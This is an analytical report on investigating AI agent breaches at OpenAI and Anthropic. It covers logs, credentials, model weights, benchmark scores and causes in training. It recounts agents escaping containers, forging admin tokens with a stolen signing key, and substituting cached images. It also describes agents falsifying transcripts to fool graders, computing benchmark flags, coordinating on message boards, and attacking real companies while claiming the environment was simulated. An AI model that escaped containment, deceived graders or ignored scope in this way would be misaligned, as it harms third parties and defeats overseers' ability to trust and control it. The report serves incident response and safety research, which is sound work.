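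These runs lasted at most seven minutes, while some of the July runs lasted for days, so the method might perform worse on a real breach. The method raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, 1,300 transcripts would produce about 45 false alarms, which a team could investigate by hand.

Whether an independent log can expose a falsified transcript depends on where the log is kept. The July agents saw only output that also appeared in their transcripts, so a log of messages to and from the model would have matched the falsified transcript. Only a log of what the machine actually ran could have exposed the difference. OpenAI reports that by July 9 agents had also gained full control of the virtual machine around their container, so that log would have had to be kept outside both.

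Even a good independent log supports some conclusions better than others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented company whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that an agent sends outside the company. The mail gateway logs the emails, and a separate server logs the approvals. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contains no approval. That email disproves the company's claim that the agent followed the policy. For another email, the approval log for that hour is missing, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy. To support the company's claim, the auditor would need to match every such email with an approval and show that no email could bypass the gateway.

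One confirmed outside connection disproves a lab's claim that nothing got out, but an empty boundary log supports the claim only if every path out passes through that boundary. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that outside services sign a receipt for each request they get from an agent, which would make it hard for the agent to deny or alter the request later. But if there are no receipts, the agent may still have used services that do not issue them.

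Several logs that match don't prove that the records are accurate. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, recommends checking whether different kinds of telemetry are consistent, but warns that related sensors can be consistent and still wrong. For example, two dashboards that draw on the same compromised server count as only one source.

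### The chain of thought as evidence

Investigators learned a lot from the July agents' reasoning because the agents wrote openly. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the automated graders. Their reasoning also helped expose falsified tool records, since agents sometimes commented on a successful test right after the false output. Without those comments, a reader might have mistaken some of the odd outputs for software faults.

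This openness may have depended on who the agents thought was reading. They expected a scorer to examine their tool calls but seemed unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this attitude in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A sweep for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning found none, although, like the other sweeps, it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

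A model's reasoning can also mislead investigators when the model is not hiding anything. The agent that started the main message board apparently believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, without fully realizing that its own posts had inspired them. An investigator who relied on its account would have been wrong about how the board began. The reasoning was also often too compressed to interpret with confidence, and in one case the team could not tell which of two ways of cheating an agent had in mind.

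A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested also make the records harder to trust. When a model writes that its surroundings are simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 did during its attack, it may be sincerely mistaken or making an excuse, and investigators can't tell which from its words alone. When a lab re-creates an incident to see whether the model will repeat it, the model may recognize the test and behave better than it did the first time.

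An investigator can reasonably give more weight to reasoning that describes misconduct than to reasoning that denies it, because a model trying to look innocent would have little reason to incriminate itself. But agents also announced successes and theories that turned out to be wrong, so an apparent confession is a good reason to check the telemetry, which can show whether the action took place. The reasoning itself may be the best available evidence of the motive.

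Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their proposed recorder because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons for a company that uses someone else's model, but a lab investigating its own model would lose its best evidence of intent if the chain of thought were left out. The recorder can encrypt the contents of each entry and store them separately, keeping only their hashes in the chain of log entries. A lab could store its model's reasoning the same way and release the keys only for the runs under investigation.

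## Checking what was changed: machines, credentials, weights and scores

Even a complete record of the agents' actions doesn't repair any damage, so the lab also has to inspect the things the agents could have changed. Each inspection compares the present state of something with a reference, such as an original disk image or a list of approved accounts. The comparison is reliable only if the reference is, so a match proves nothing if the agents could have altered both.

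In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, and shut down six pods (small groups of containers) that agents had started. Changes like these are easier to check for because each account, repository and pod appears by name in a list.

### Machines

Engineers normally install each machine from a standard disk image, so they can compare a hash of every file on the machine with a hash of the same file in the image. Some differences are normal, such as logs and temporary data, and the rest need an explanation. The comparison shouldn't run on the suspect machine, because an intruder with root access (full control) can alter the software that reads the files so that it returns the originals. Investigators instead copy the disk and read the copy on a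 clean machine. They also have to copy the memory before switching the suspect machine off, because some malicious code is never written to the disk.

On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of its host. From there they became administrators of the whole cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. A cluster administrator can start a container on almost any machine in the cluster and attach a machine's disk to it. One of the agents' pods (sets of containers) mounted a copy of a host's disk. After that, every machine in the cluster was suspect, even if no one had seen an agent on it.

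A list of what exists after a breach can also omit things that were created and then deleted. OpenAI's chronology records that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 that day, before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The entry doesn't identify who or what deleted them, but if the agents did, responders would have needed the cluster's logs to learn that those pods had existed.

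The agents created load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud account. Load balancers pass internet traffic to internal machines, so the agents may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. Comparing files on the hosts would not have revealed this change, so engineers also have to compare the cloud account's settings with the approved configuration.

### When to clean and when to rebuild

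Responders can clean a machine by undoing the changes they find, or rebuild it by discarding everything and reinstalling from a trusted source. Cleaning is reasonable if records that the intruder couldn't reach show everything it could have changed. For example, it might be reasonable when an agent had an ordinary account and wrote files to one folder.

Cleaning a system is unreliable once an intruder has had administrator control. If responders had an independent 95% chance of finding each of 22 rogue accounts, they would find all 22 only about a third of the time, and one missed account is enough to let the intruder back in.

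OpenAI reinstalled the hosts it knew agents had compromised and removed the footholds it knew about. It also began fully rebuilding the cluster, the Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage, which covers any footholds it didn't know about. That seems the right choice given how much control the agents had. Hugging Face also rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised there.

Hosts that run short-lived containers are easy to replace because they are interchangeable. Databases and storage are harder to replace because the lab needs to keep their contents, and an intruder may have hidden something there. Rebuilding also destroys evidence unless someone copies the disks first, as OpenAI did with the package server's storage on July 5.

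Rebuilding a machine with the same software brings back that software's flaws. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server on July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, which would have suggested that the repair had worked, but agents were back online within two days. OpenAI attributes this to a separate, previously unknown flaw and does not report that anything left over from the first break-in helped them.

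### Keys that outlive accounts

To check accounts, responders compare the existing accounts with the approved ones. They can easily stop before finding every unauthorized account. On June 26, agents created two administrator accounts on the package server, nine minutes apart, but OpenAI's description of the July 5 response mentions only one. The rebuild presumably removed both. If responders had cleaned the server instead of rebuilding it, an overlooked account would have let the agents back in.

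An inventory of accounts also misses access that doesn't depend on an account. On July 9, agents got the rebuilt server to issue them anonymous access tokens valid for a year. They failed to turn these into administrator access, but a list of users would not have shown the tokens.

The most serious case began on July 13, when agents stole the server's signing key. The server gives each user a token that lists the user's privileges and is signed with this key. When a user presents a token, the server checks the signature and, if it is valid, grants the listed privileges. Anyone with the key can therefore forge a token that grants administrator rights.

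Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, were exploring the server's cache. They found the stored key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all of which the earlier agents had left in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They forged a new token, which again gave agents administrator access. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted.

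Nobody cleaned up between July 13 and July 19 because nobody had noticed the theft. Even if responders had deleted every rogue account, repository and plugin, the next agent to find the key would still have got in. Searching for copies of the key would not have been enough either, because agents had also sent it to an outside site. The only reliable remedy was to replace the key, which makes every copy useless, including any that nobody finds.

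For the same reason, responders should replace every secret that an intruder could have read, whether or not anyone saw the intruder use it. At OpenAI that would include the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19. OpenAI may well have replaced them all, but its technical report lists many other repairs without mentioning this one. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. Responders should rebuild a machine before issuing new secrets to it, because an intruder still on the machine could read them.

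### Software packages and images

A machine rebuilt from a bad copy of the software is compromised from the start. On July 9, agents tried to compromise the targets in their own tests in a similar way.

The targets ran in containers, and each container starts from an image, which contains all the files it needs. The agents published their own image through an outside account. They then sent the package server a request that it interpreted in two ways, so it fetched their image from outside but cached it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. The next target to start from an image with that name could have run the agents' image, which would have let the agents run any command on the machine they were supposed to break into.

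OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked. It found no evidence that another workload ran the image, but it doesn't describe how it searched. The server's download log is the obvious place to look, but agents had administrator access to that server from July 13, so they may have been able to alter it. A list of the images each host ran would be better evidence, at least for hosts that agents never controlled.

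The trick depended on requesting an image by name. If a lab requests the image by its hash instead, a substituted image fails the check because its contents differ. A publisher's signature gives similar protection if the machine that runs the software checks it. But a signature shows only that someone with the publisher's key signed the package, so it is weak evidence after an intruder has reached the system that builds and signs the software.

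Agents got close to that at Hugging Face. They proposed a change to a private source-code repository, and the system that automatically tests proposed code ran the agents' code, which sent a signal over the network. The change never reached a release. Still, after an episode like this, the safest check is to rebuild the software from reviewed source code on a clean machine and compare the result with the published version. This works only if the build process always produces identical files from the same source, and many don't.

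### "No evidence of tampering"

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, and that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models, datasets and applications on its site. "Verified clean" is the stronger assurance because it suggests that staff checked each package against a reference, though the company doesn't describe how. "No evidence of tampering" means only that they looked for signs of tampering and found none.

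The difference probably reflects what the company could check. It builds its own packages, so it knows what should be in them. But users upload the models and datasets, and the agents held 14 exposed user credentials that allowed changes. A change made with a valid credential looks like the owner's work, so only the owner can be certain that someone else made it.

How reassuring "no evidence" is depends on how likely the search was to find tampering that did occur. If *p* is the probability of tampering before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it, then, ignoring false alarms, the probability that remains after a search finds nothing is:

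*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If there is a 20% chance of tampering before a search, finding nothing lowers it to about 2% when the search would catch 90% of tampering, but only to about 15% when it would catch 30%. A complete comparison with trusted hashes would catch close to 100%, so it can support a claim that nothing changed. Companies that report "no evidence" could make the statement far more useful by saying what they compared, over what period, and what kinds of change they would have missed.

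Such statements are also provisional. OpenAI reported in August that one workload had repurposed a public Hugging Face dataset repository to hold private data it had taken. OpenAI doesn't say whose repository it was. If it belonged to an uninvolved user, the workload had tampered with a public dataset, and Hugging Face had not found this by July 16. The July statement still stands if agents had created the repository themselves.

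An early reassurance about OpenAI's own systems may also have been wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reported on August 1 that a wider search of logs from earlier in the year had found more escapes. According to one of its sources, none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network. On August 26, OpenAI disclosed that on May 26 agents had used exposed credentials to create a private dataset on Hugging Face and to run applications there that relayed their web traffic. Reuters could not establish when the escapes it reported had happened, so these may be different events.

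### Model weights

A finished model's weights should never change, so a lab can check them with a hash. The lab computes the hash when it saves the model, stores it somewhere the research machines can't write to, and compares it with a hash of the current file after a breach. A model still in training is harder to check because its weights change at every step. The lab can hash each checkpoint as it saves it, but it has no reference for the steps in between. Repeating those steps may not show whether the weights were altered, since large training runs often don't give exactly the same numbers twice.

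A hash can show that a file was changed but not that it was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original as it was. To detect theft, investigators check the logs of who read the file and the volume of outgoing traffic. Volume is a useful test because large models take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte. That is almost 1,400 times the size of the largest transfer for which OpenAI gives a figure, a dataset of 731 megabytes. Even if an agent had spread the copying evenly over the six days from July 13 to July 19, it would have had to send about two megabytes a second. That should stand out on a package server, which mostly receives data from the internet and sends out little more than requests.

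The test is weaker for smaller files. An agent could send out a few hundred megabytes of source code or training data without changing the totals much, and the July agents did move files of that size.

OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt to copy or alter model weights, but it also describes no check of the weights' hashes or of traffic volume. The agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them no apparent reason to take weights. But by July 19 they had administrator access to a research cluster and had read hundreds of secrets, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those secrets gave access to stored weights. After the breach, OpenAI moved the affected family of models to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. New keys protect the weights against someone who stole the old ones, but they don't show whether anyone had already made a copy. The report would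 have been more useful if it had said whether OpenAI compared the hashes, because outsiders have no way to find out.

### Whether the scores stand

A lab keeps its test settings and grading code under version control, which records every change and who made it. After a breach, staff can compare the files used in each run with the approved version. This would catch an agent that edited the grading code in the repository, but not one that changed the test during the run.

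At 17:00 on July 19, an agent at OpenAI replaced the programs that accepted connections to its target with programs under its own control. A check of the stored settings could have missed this, because they may have stayed correct throughout. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag, the hidden piece of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI says the agent solved the intended challenge by exploiting a real memory flaw in the target software. That may be true, but the flag alone can't show it, because agents already had root access inside a target by then.

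In a later account, quoted in Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI says five agents built on other agents' work that day to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The technical report of August 26 doesn't mention the grading code. Reading the code changes nothing on the machine, so an integrity check would pass, but it makes the test less reliable. An agent that knows exactly what the grader looks for can aim at that instead of doing the task, and later models can do the same if the code reaches a shared message board or training data.

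The ExploitGym scores from earlier in July have a more basic weakness. The benchmark computes its flags with a keyed hash, a function that combines an input with a secret value called a seed. Wijk and colleagues report that agents reproduced this computation within hours of setting up the main message board, and that one confirmed its target's real flag matched the result for the default seed. OpenAI's grader would have accepted a flag computed this way for any task. A private seed would probably have prevented this.

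Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. A model that could honestly solve 420 of the others would score 47%, but if its agents also submitted computed flags for these 198, its score would rise to 69%. A correct flag for one of the 198 tasks must come from either a real advance or cheating, and there are few enough of these tasks for staff to examine each such flag.

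OpenAI writes that the agents did all their hacking "for no improvement on evaluation score". This is true in the sense that a computed flag would already have passed, so attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing. The statement leaves out how many agents submitted such flags, and OpenAI has not published corrected scores with its account of the incident.

Scores can also be too low. Some agents may have run out of time to submit a correct flag while they were still trying to make it look legitimate. Others risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to learn something for the group. A low score from a run like that is weak evidence of what the model can do.

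Deleting the runs that used the message board would introduce another bias, because those agents mostly had the hardest tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Without those runs, the average score would rise. It would be fairer to drop the same tasks for every model and say so. The imaginary model above would then score 420 out of 700, or 60%, which is not comparable with an older result out of 898.

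The Kimi K3 case is simpler. The model downloaded the answer key from GitHub and read it, as ComplexDiscovery describes, so its answers to the questions it looked up can't count as evidence of ability. Any answer after the download in the same run is also doubtful, even if the transcript shows the model working it out, because the model could have read the solution first and then reconstructed a path to it. Answers from before the download could stand, but in practice it is easier to block GitHub and rerun the whole test.

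Repeating the test is usually the best way to settle a doubtful score. In a hacking benchmark, staff may be able to do this without the model, by running the attack program that an agent submitted against a fresh copy of the target with a new flag. If the program retrieves the new flag, the attack works, whatever else the agent was doing at the time. This does not show that the agent found the attack alone, and agents with the same task sometimes formed teams on the July message board. To measure what a single agent can do, the lab has to run the test again with the agents properly separated.

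### Models trained during the breach

A false score does more damage in training than in a test because it changes the model. The message board and the route to the internet were open while the internal research model went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A hash check would pass every checkpoint from that period because the files are exactly what the training process produced. But the process departed from OpenAI's design. Agents had help from one another and from the internet on tasks that were supposed to allow neither, and some received rewards for getting around the limits.

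Labs usually replace a corrupted file with the last good copy, but to do the same for a model, they first have to decide when the trouble started. At OpenAI, the messages began on May 12 and the route to the internet through the package server opened on May 26, so the messages could have influenced a checkpoint from May 20, but the route could not. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June. A run that began in June would have no clean checkpoint from reinforcement learning, so the lab would have to return to the model from before that stage or abandon the model.

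The lab also has to find every model that descends from an affected one. Researchers copy checkpoints, train them further, and use one model's outputs to train another. Searching storage for matching hashes finds only exact copies. It misses models that have been converted to a more compact number format, which changes nearly every byte, or trained further, which changes the weights. Searching the machines that are currently running models misses checkpoints nobody is using. The most dependable method is to keep a record of each checkpoint's parent and the sources of its training data, so that staff can trace all the descendants of an affected model.

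OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all workloads involving the affected model family. On July 25 it also stopped training and using models derived from the internal research model. On July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how it traced any of these workloads or models. The six-day gap suggests that its first list relied at least partly on people's memory or on which models were busy, since a complete lineage record would have turned up a little-used checkpoint as quickly as a busy one.

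A model can be affected without being descended from another affected model. The agents that reused the stolen signing key on July 19 were running on an internal model from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next planned release. OpenAI stresses that this model and Astra had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. This is reassuring because the known exposure took place during reinforcement learning, which is normally part of post-training. But it leaves open whether Astra's own training used the same package server while the board was up. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", but it did not name the others.

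A lab in this position therefore needs a second list of every model that trained with access to the compromised service during the breach, regardless of ancestry, which it could compile from the system that schedules training runs. It would also have to trace the transcripts from those runs. Labs reuse model outputs as training data, so a transcript of agents sharing exploits could end up in the training set of a model that never had access to the service. OpenAI says it is strengthening its filters for such data. Labeling the affected runs would let a lab exclude all their transcripts, including any that a filter might miss.

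## Finding the cause: faulty setup, faulty model, or both

Investigators have to work out how much of a breach came from the test environment and how much from the model. If a model tends to look for a way out whenever a task goes badly, a lab can rebuild every machine and still have the same breach again. Separating the two causes is difficult because most breaches need both. Claude did harm only because the test machines were online and it kept going after the first sign of a real company. It is more useful to vary one factor while holding the other fixed, and measure how often the harm still occurs, than to argue about which was the true cause.

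### A diagnosis that lasted six weeks

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and it had some good reasons. The prompts were wrong about the internet connection and set no scope, and the models mostly wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise. The newest of the three models known to be involved, an internal research model, also stopped on its own after recognizing a real company. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better, though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

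In September, Anthropic also blamed the models. It named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had first found a contextual cause and now added a cognitive one. The facts about the setup had not changed since July, but Anthropic no longer took the models' accounts of themselves at face value. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

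### Questioning the model at the decision points

Investigators usually start with the reasoning just before each harmful step. For Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI, the crucial reasoning came at actions 81 and 82 of 1,881. It first remarked that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Its reasons included security certificates from authorities it didn't recognize and a system date in 2026, which it took as proof of staging, but the certificates and the date were both genuine.

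To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model ignored the matter in 27% of its actions. But even when the original model did make a judgment, it chose "real" less than 2% of the time. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

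Investigators can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a person and see how the model answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

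An investigator who asked only one question could therefore have been misled. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the similar name, said it had authorization in 75% of its answers. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. Because that follow-up question strongly hints at the right answer, the concession shows that the model could apply the rule when someone pointed it out, but is weak evidence of what the model believed during the attack.

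### Changing one condition at a time

Resampling depends less on what a model reports about itself. Investigators take the transcript up to a chosen action, change one thing, let the model continue many times and count how often it still does harm. When the continuation runs for several turns, another Claude model simulates the tool outputs. Anthropic also used models to grade most of the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

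| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs that the site is real | Notes that it may be real: 11%, then 88%. Acts outside the sandbox: about 45% both times |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Reminder of the task's scope as the latest message | Stops: 0%, then 90% |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops: 0%, then 40% |
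| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Record showing that the business is years old | Engages with the site: 69%, then 67% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Notice on the system that access is not permitted | Engages with the site: 69%, then 23% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Message from the operator prohibiting access | Engages with the site: 69%, then 0% |
| Research model, recognizing a real company | A fictional name in place of the real one | Backs off within ten actions: 5.5%, then 0% |
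| Research model, recognizing a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target is real | Backs off within ten actions: 5.5%, then 100% |

All three models had an internet connection they were not supposed to have, but they responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof made no difference, but a clear statement about permission did. A better prompt might well have prevented its attack. Mythos 5 is more worrying because the evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. It dropped its original plan only when Anthropic added a line saying explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of the runs.

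The scope reminder's effect faded, which suggests that a model's own reasoning can lead it to disregard a rule within a few turns. However, Anthropic inserted the reminder when the model was already well into its attack. A rule in the original prompt might have stayed effective for longer, but these experiments did not test that.

Editing a transcript can itself change a model's behavior. When Anthropic inserted a neutral statement into the research model's reasoning, the model backed off 14% of the time instead of 5.5%. The jump to 100% is far too large to explain this way, but the interruption alone could cause a smaller effect. Investigators therefore need a neutral edit to compare with.

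An easy way to quit also made a large difference in another experiment, where Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if its environment had failed. From the point where its target disappeared, the model always quit within four turns, but from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of a way to quit was therefore part of the cause, and providing one seems to work best before the model starts looking for alternatives.

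The reruns also undermined the most hopeful finding from July. When Anthropic replayed the point where the research model had stopped, the model usually continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued until its budget ran out. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate. Under either one, a single stop was weak evidence that newer models behave better.

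### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the models' activations, using two tools. A natural language autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a paragraph of text. A "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come just before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens picked up words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written that it was.

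This hints that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the autoencoder can make things up, and Anthropic does not report how often it wrongly describes a simulated environment as real, so it is hard to know how many of the 44 cases are false alarms.

The tool also described some of the models' answers as rationalizations. In 210 answers, the research model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target, then continued with its task anyway. Ten of these answers showed a stable sign of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it would have found nothing about half the time even if rationalization were equally common in both groups. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation. The model was writing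 an argument for continuing, so an accurate description of the text might call it a justification.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak, which seems right. The revised diagnosis does not depend on it, because the reruns had already shown that Mythos 5 responded to evidence in what it said but not in what it did.

### Re-enacting the incidents from the start

A model rerun from the middle of a transcript starts with a long record of misconduct in its context, either its own or another model's, and may continue the attack only because it is already under way. Anthropic therefore also built simulations that start from the beginning, in which an automated auditor creates the simulated environment and tries to draw out bad behavior.

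In the hacking scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The sandbox scenario uses ordinary programming and data tasks that the model can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary. The third scenario is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents have left instructions. The exploits are deliberately easy, so the scenario tests the model's willingness more than its skill.

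| Model | Severe harm in the hacking scenario | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the outlier in the hacking figures, which come from 150 runs. But Anthropic's figures don't support its broader claim that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across all the re-enactments. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox more often, and every production model scored zero in the Hugging Face scenario.

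The models also did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking scenario, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The older models may have done better because they were less able to do serious harm, rather than less willing. The ranking also changes with the situation. When Anthropic had different models take over just as the research model began attacking its target's neighbors, Opus 4.6 declined to proceed about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never declined. Since a comparison with this many runs gave such mixed results, three incidents in three different tests could not have shown which model was safest.

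The biggest problem with the simulations is that the models may be able to tell they are in one. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, and it was right. In 76% of the harmful runs by Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models may have noticed that they were in a test, perhaps because the messages from supposed humans read as if a model had written them. Or they may have had the same bias as Mythos 5 and happened to be correct.

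Mythos 5 behaved the same way on the real internet as it did in the simulation. It also took most of the out-of-scope actions at AISI, which the misconfiguration at Irregular can't explain. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have a real tendency to do harm in hacking tests, even if 82% is a poor estimate of how often. The published accounts contain no such incident for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Their rates of 31% and 33% could be too high, if the models were less careful because they knew nobody would get hurt, or too low, if they suspected that someone was checking their conduct.

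### Tracing the behavior back through training

If a model has a harmful tendency, the next step is to find where it came from. Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2–4% of recent models' training episodes, and the rate did not rise during training.

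Mythos 5 was much less likely to excuse reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and did so in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw made some intended solutions unavailable. In one episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

The websites in those tasks really were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit could produce the behavior on PyPI even if no training task rewarded an attack on a real system. The rate fell as Mythos 5 trained, which suggests that this stage of training did not consistently reward the habit, although an earlier stage could have created it.

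Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the problem. It developed a few exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without, which staff found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued the training with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the new copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

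This is good evidence that the exercises help, because both models started from the same point. But it doesn't show that the few early exercises would have prevented the attack through PyPI, since the later set was broader. The two original versions also differed in that the released one had been penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That might have made it less likely to ask whether a target was in scope, and the published results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the exercises.

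Another experiment links training to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. This supports the idea that learning to cheat in training can make a model willing to break into other companies' systems.

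### Impossible tasks and long runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigators were less able to run such experiments because they had shut down the internal research model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that neither they nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. The analysis therefore relies mostly on records of which agents misbehaved and how the model's behavior changed during training.

OpenAI names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The agents' message board provides evidence on the impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved.

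Agents that had no honest way to succeed apparently looked for a way to cheat, and their reasoning supports this. Time may also explain part of the difference, because a stuck agent keeps searching after it could have stopped had it solved the task, which gives it longer to come across the board.

OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above those in its products, and agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the limits, this is closer to an experiment than the comparison between tasks is. But it doesn't show whether long reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules or just gives it more opportunities. OpenAI could check by comparing how often agents probed the boundary per thousand actions early and late in their runs.

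An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is well above the 198 tasks for which OpenAI's models had never submitted a correct flag. If the estimate is right, the models had submitted correct flags for at least 70 tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so some models may have been cheating on this benchmark before the incident without anyone noticing.

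The impossible tasks put pressure on the agents, but the instructions did not mislead them. Wijk and colleagues found that the prompt clearly told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and that the agents knew the attack was out of scope. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The setup made the attack much more likely but not inevitable, since OpenAI also describes agents that saw the same board, called the hacking unethical and left.

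OpenAI also found signs of the tendency in training. It used a model to review reasoning from millions of past runs, and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Some of the misbehavior earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that offered no way to set one, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Another agent was supposed to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

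Rewarding a model for such behavior should lead to more of it, so this is the most direct public evidence of a cause in training. But it is still a correlation, and probing may also have increased because the model was becoming more capable and found more openings.

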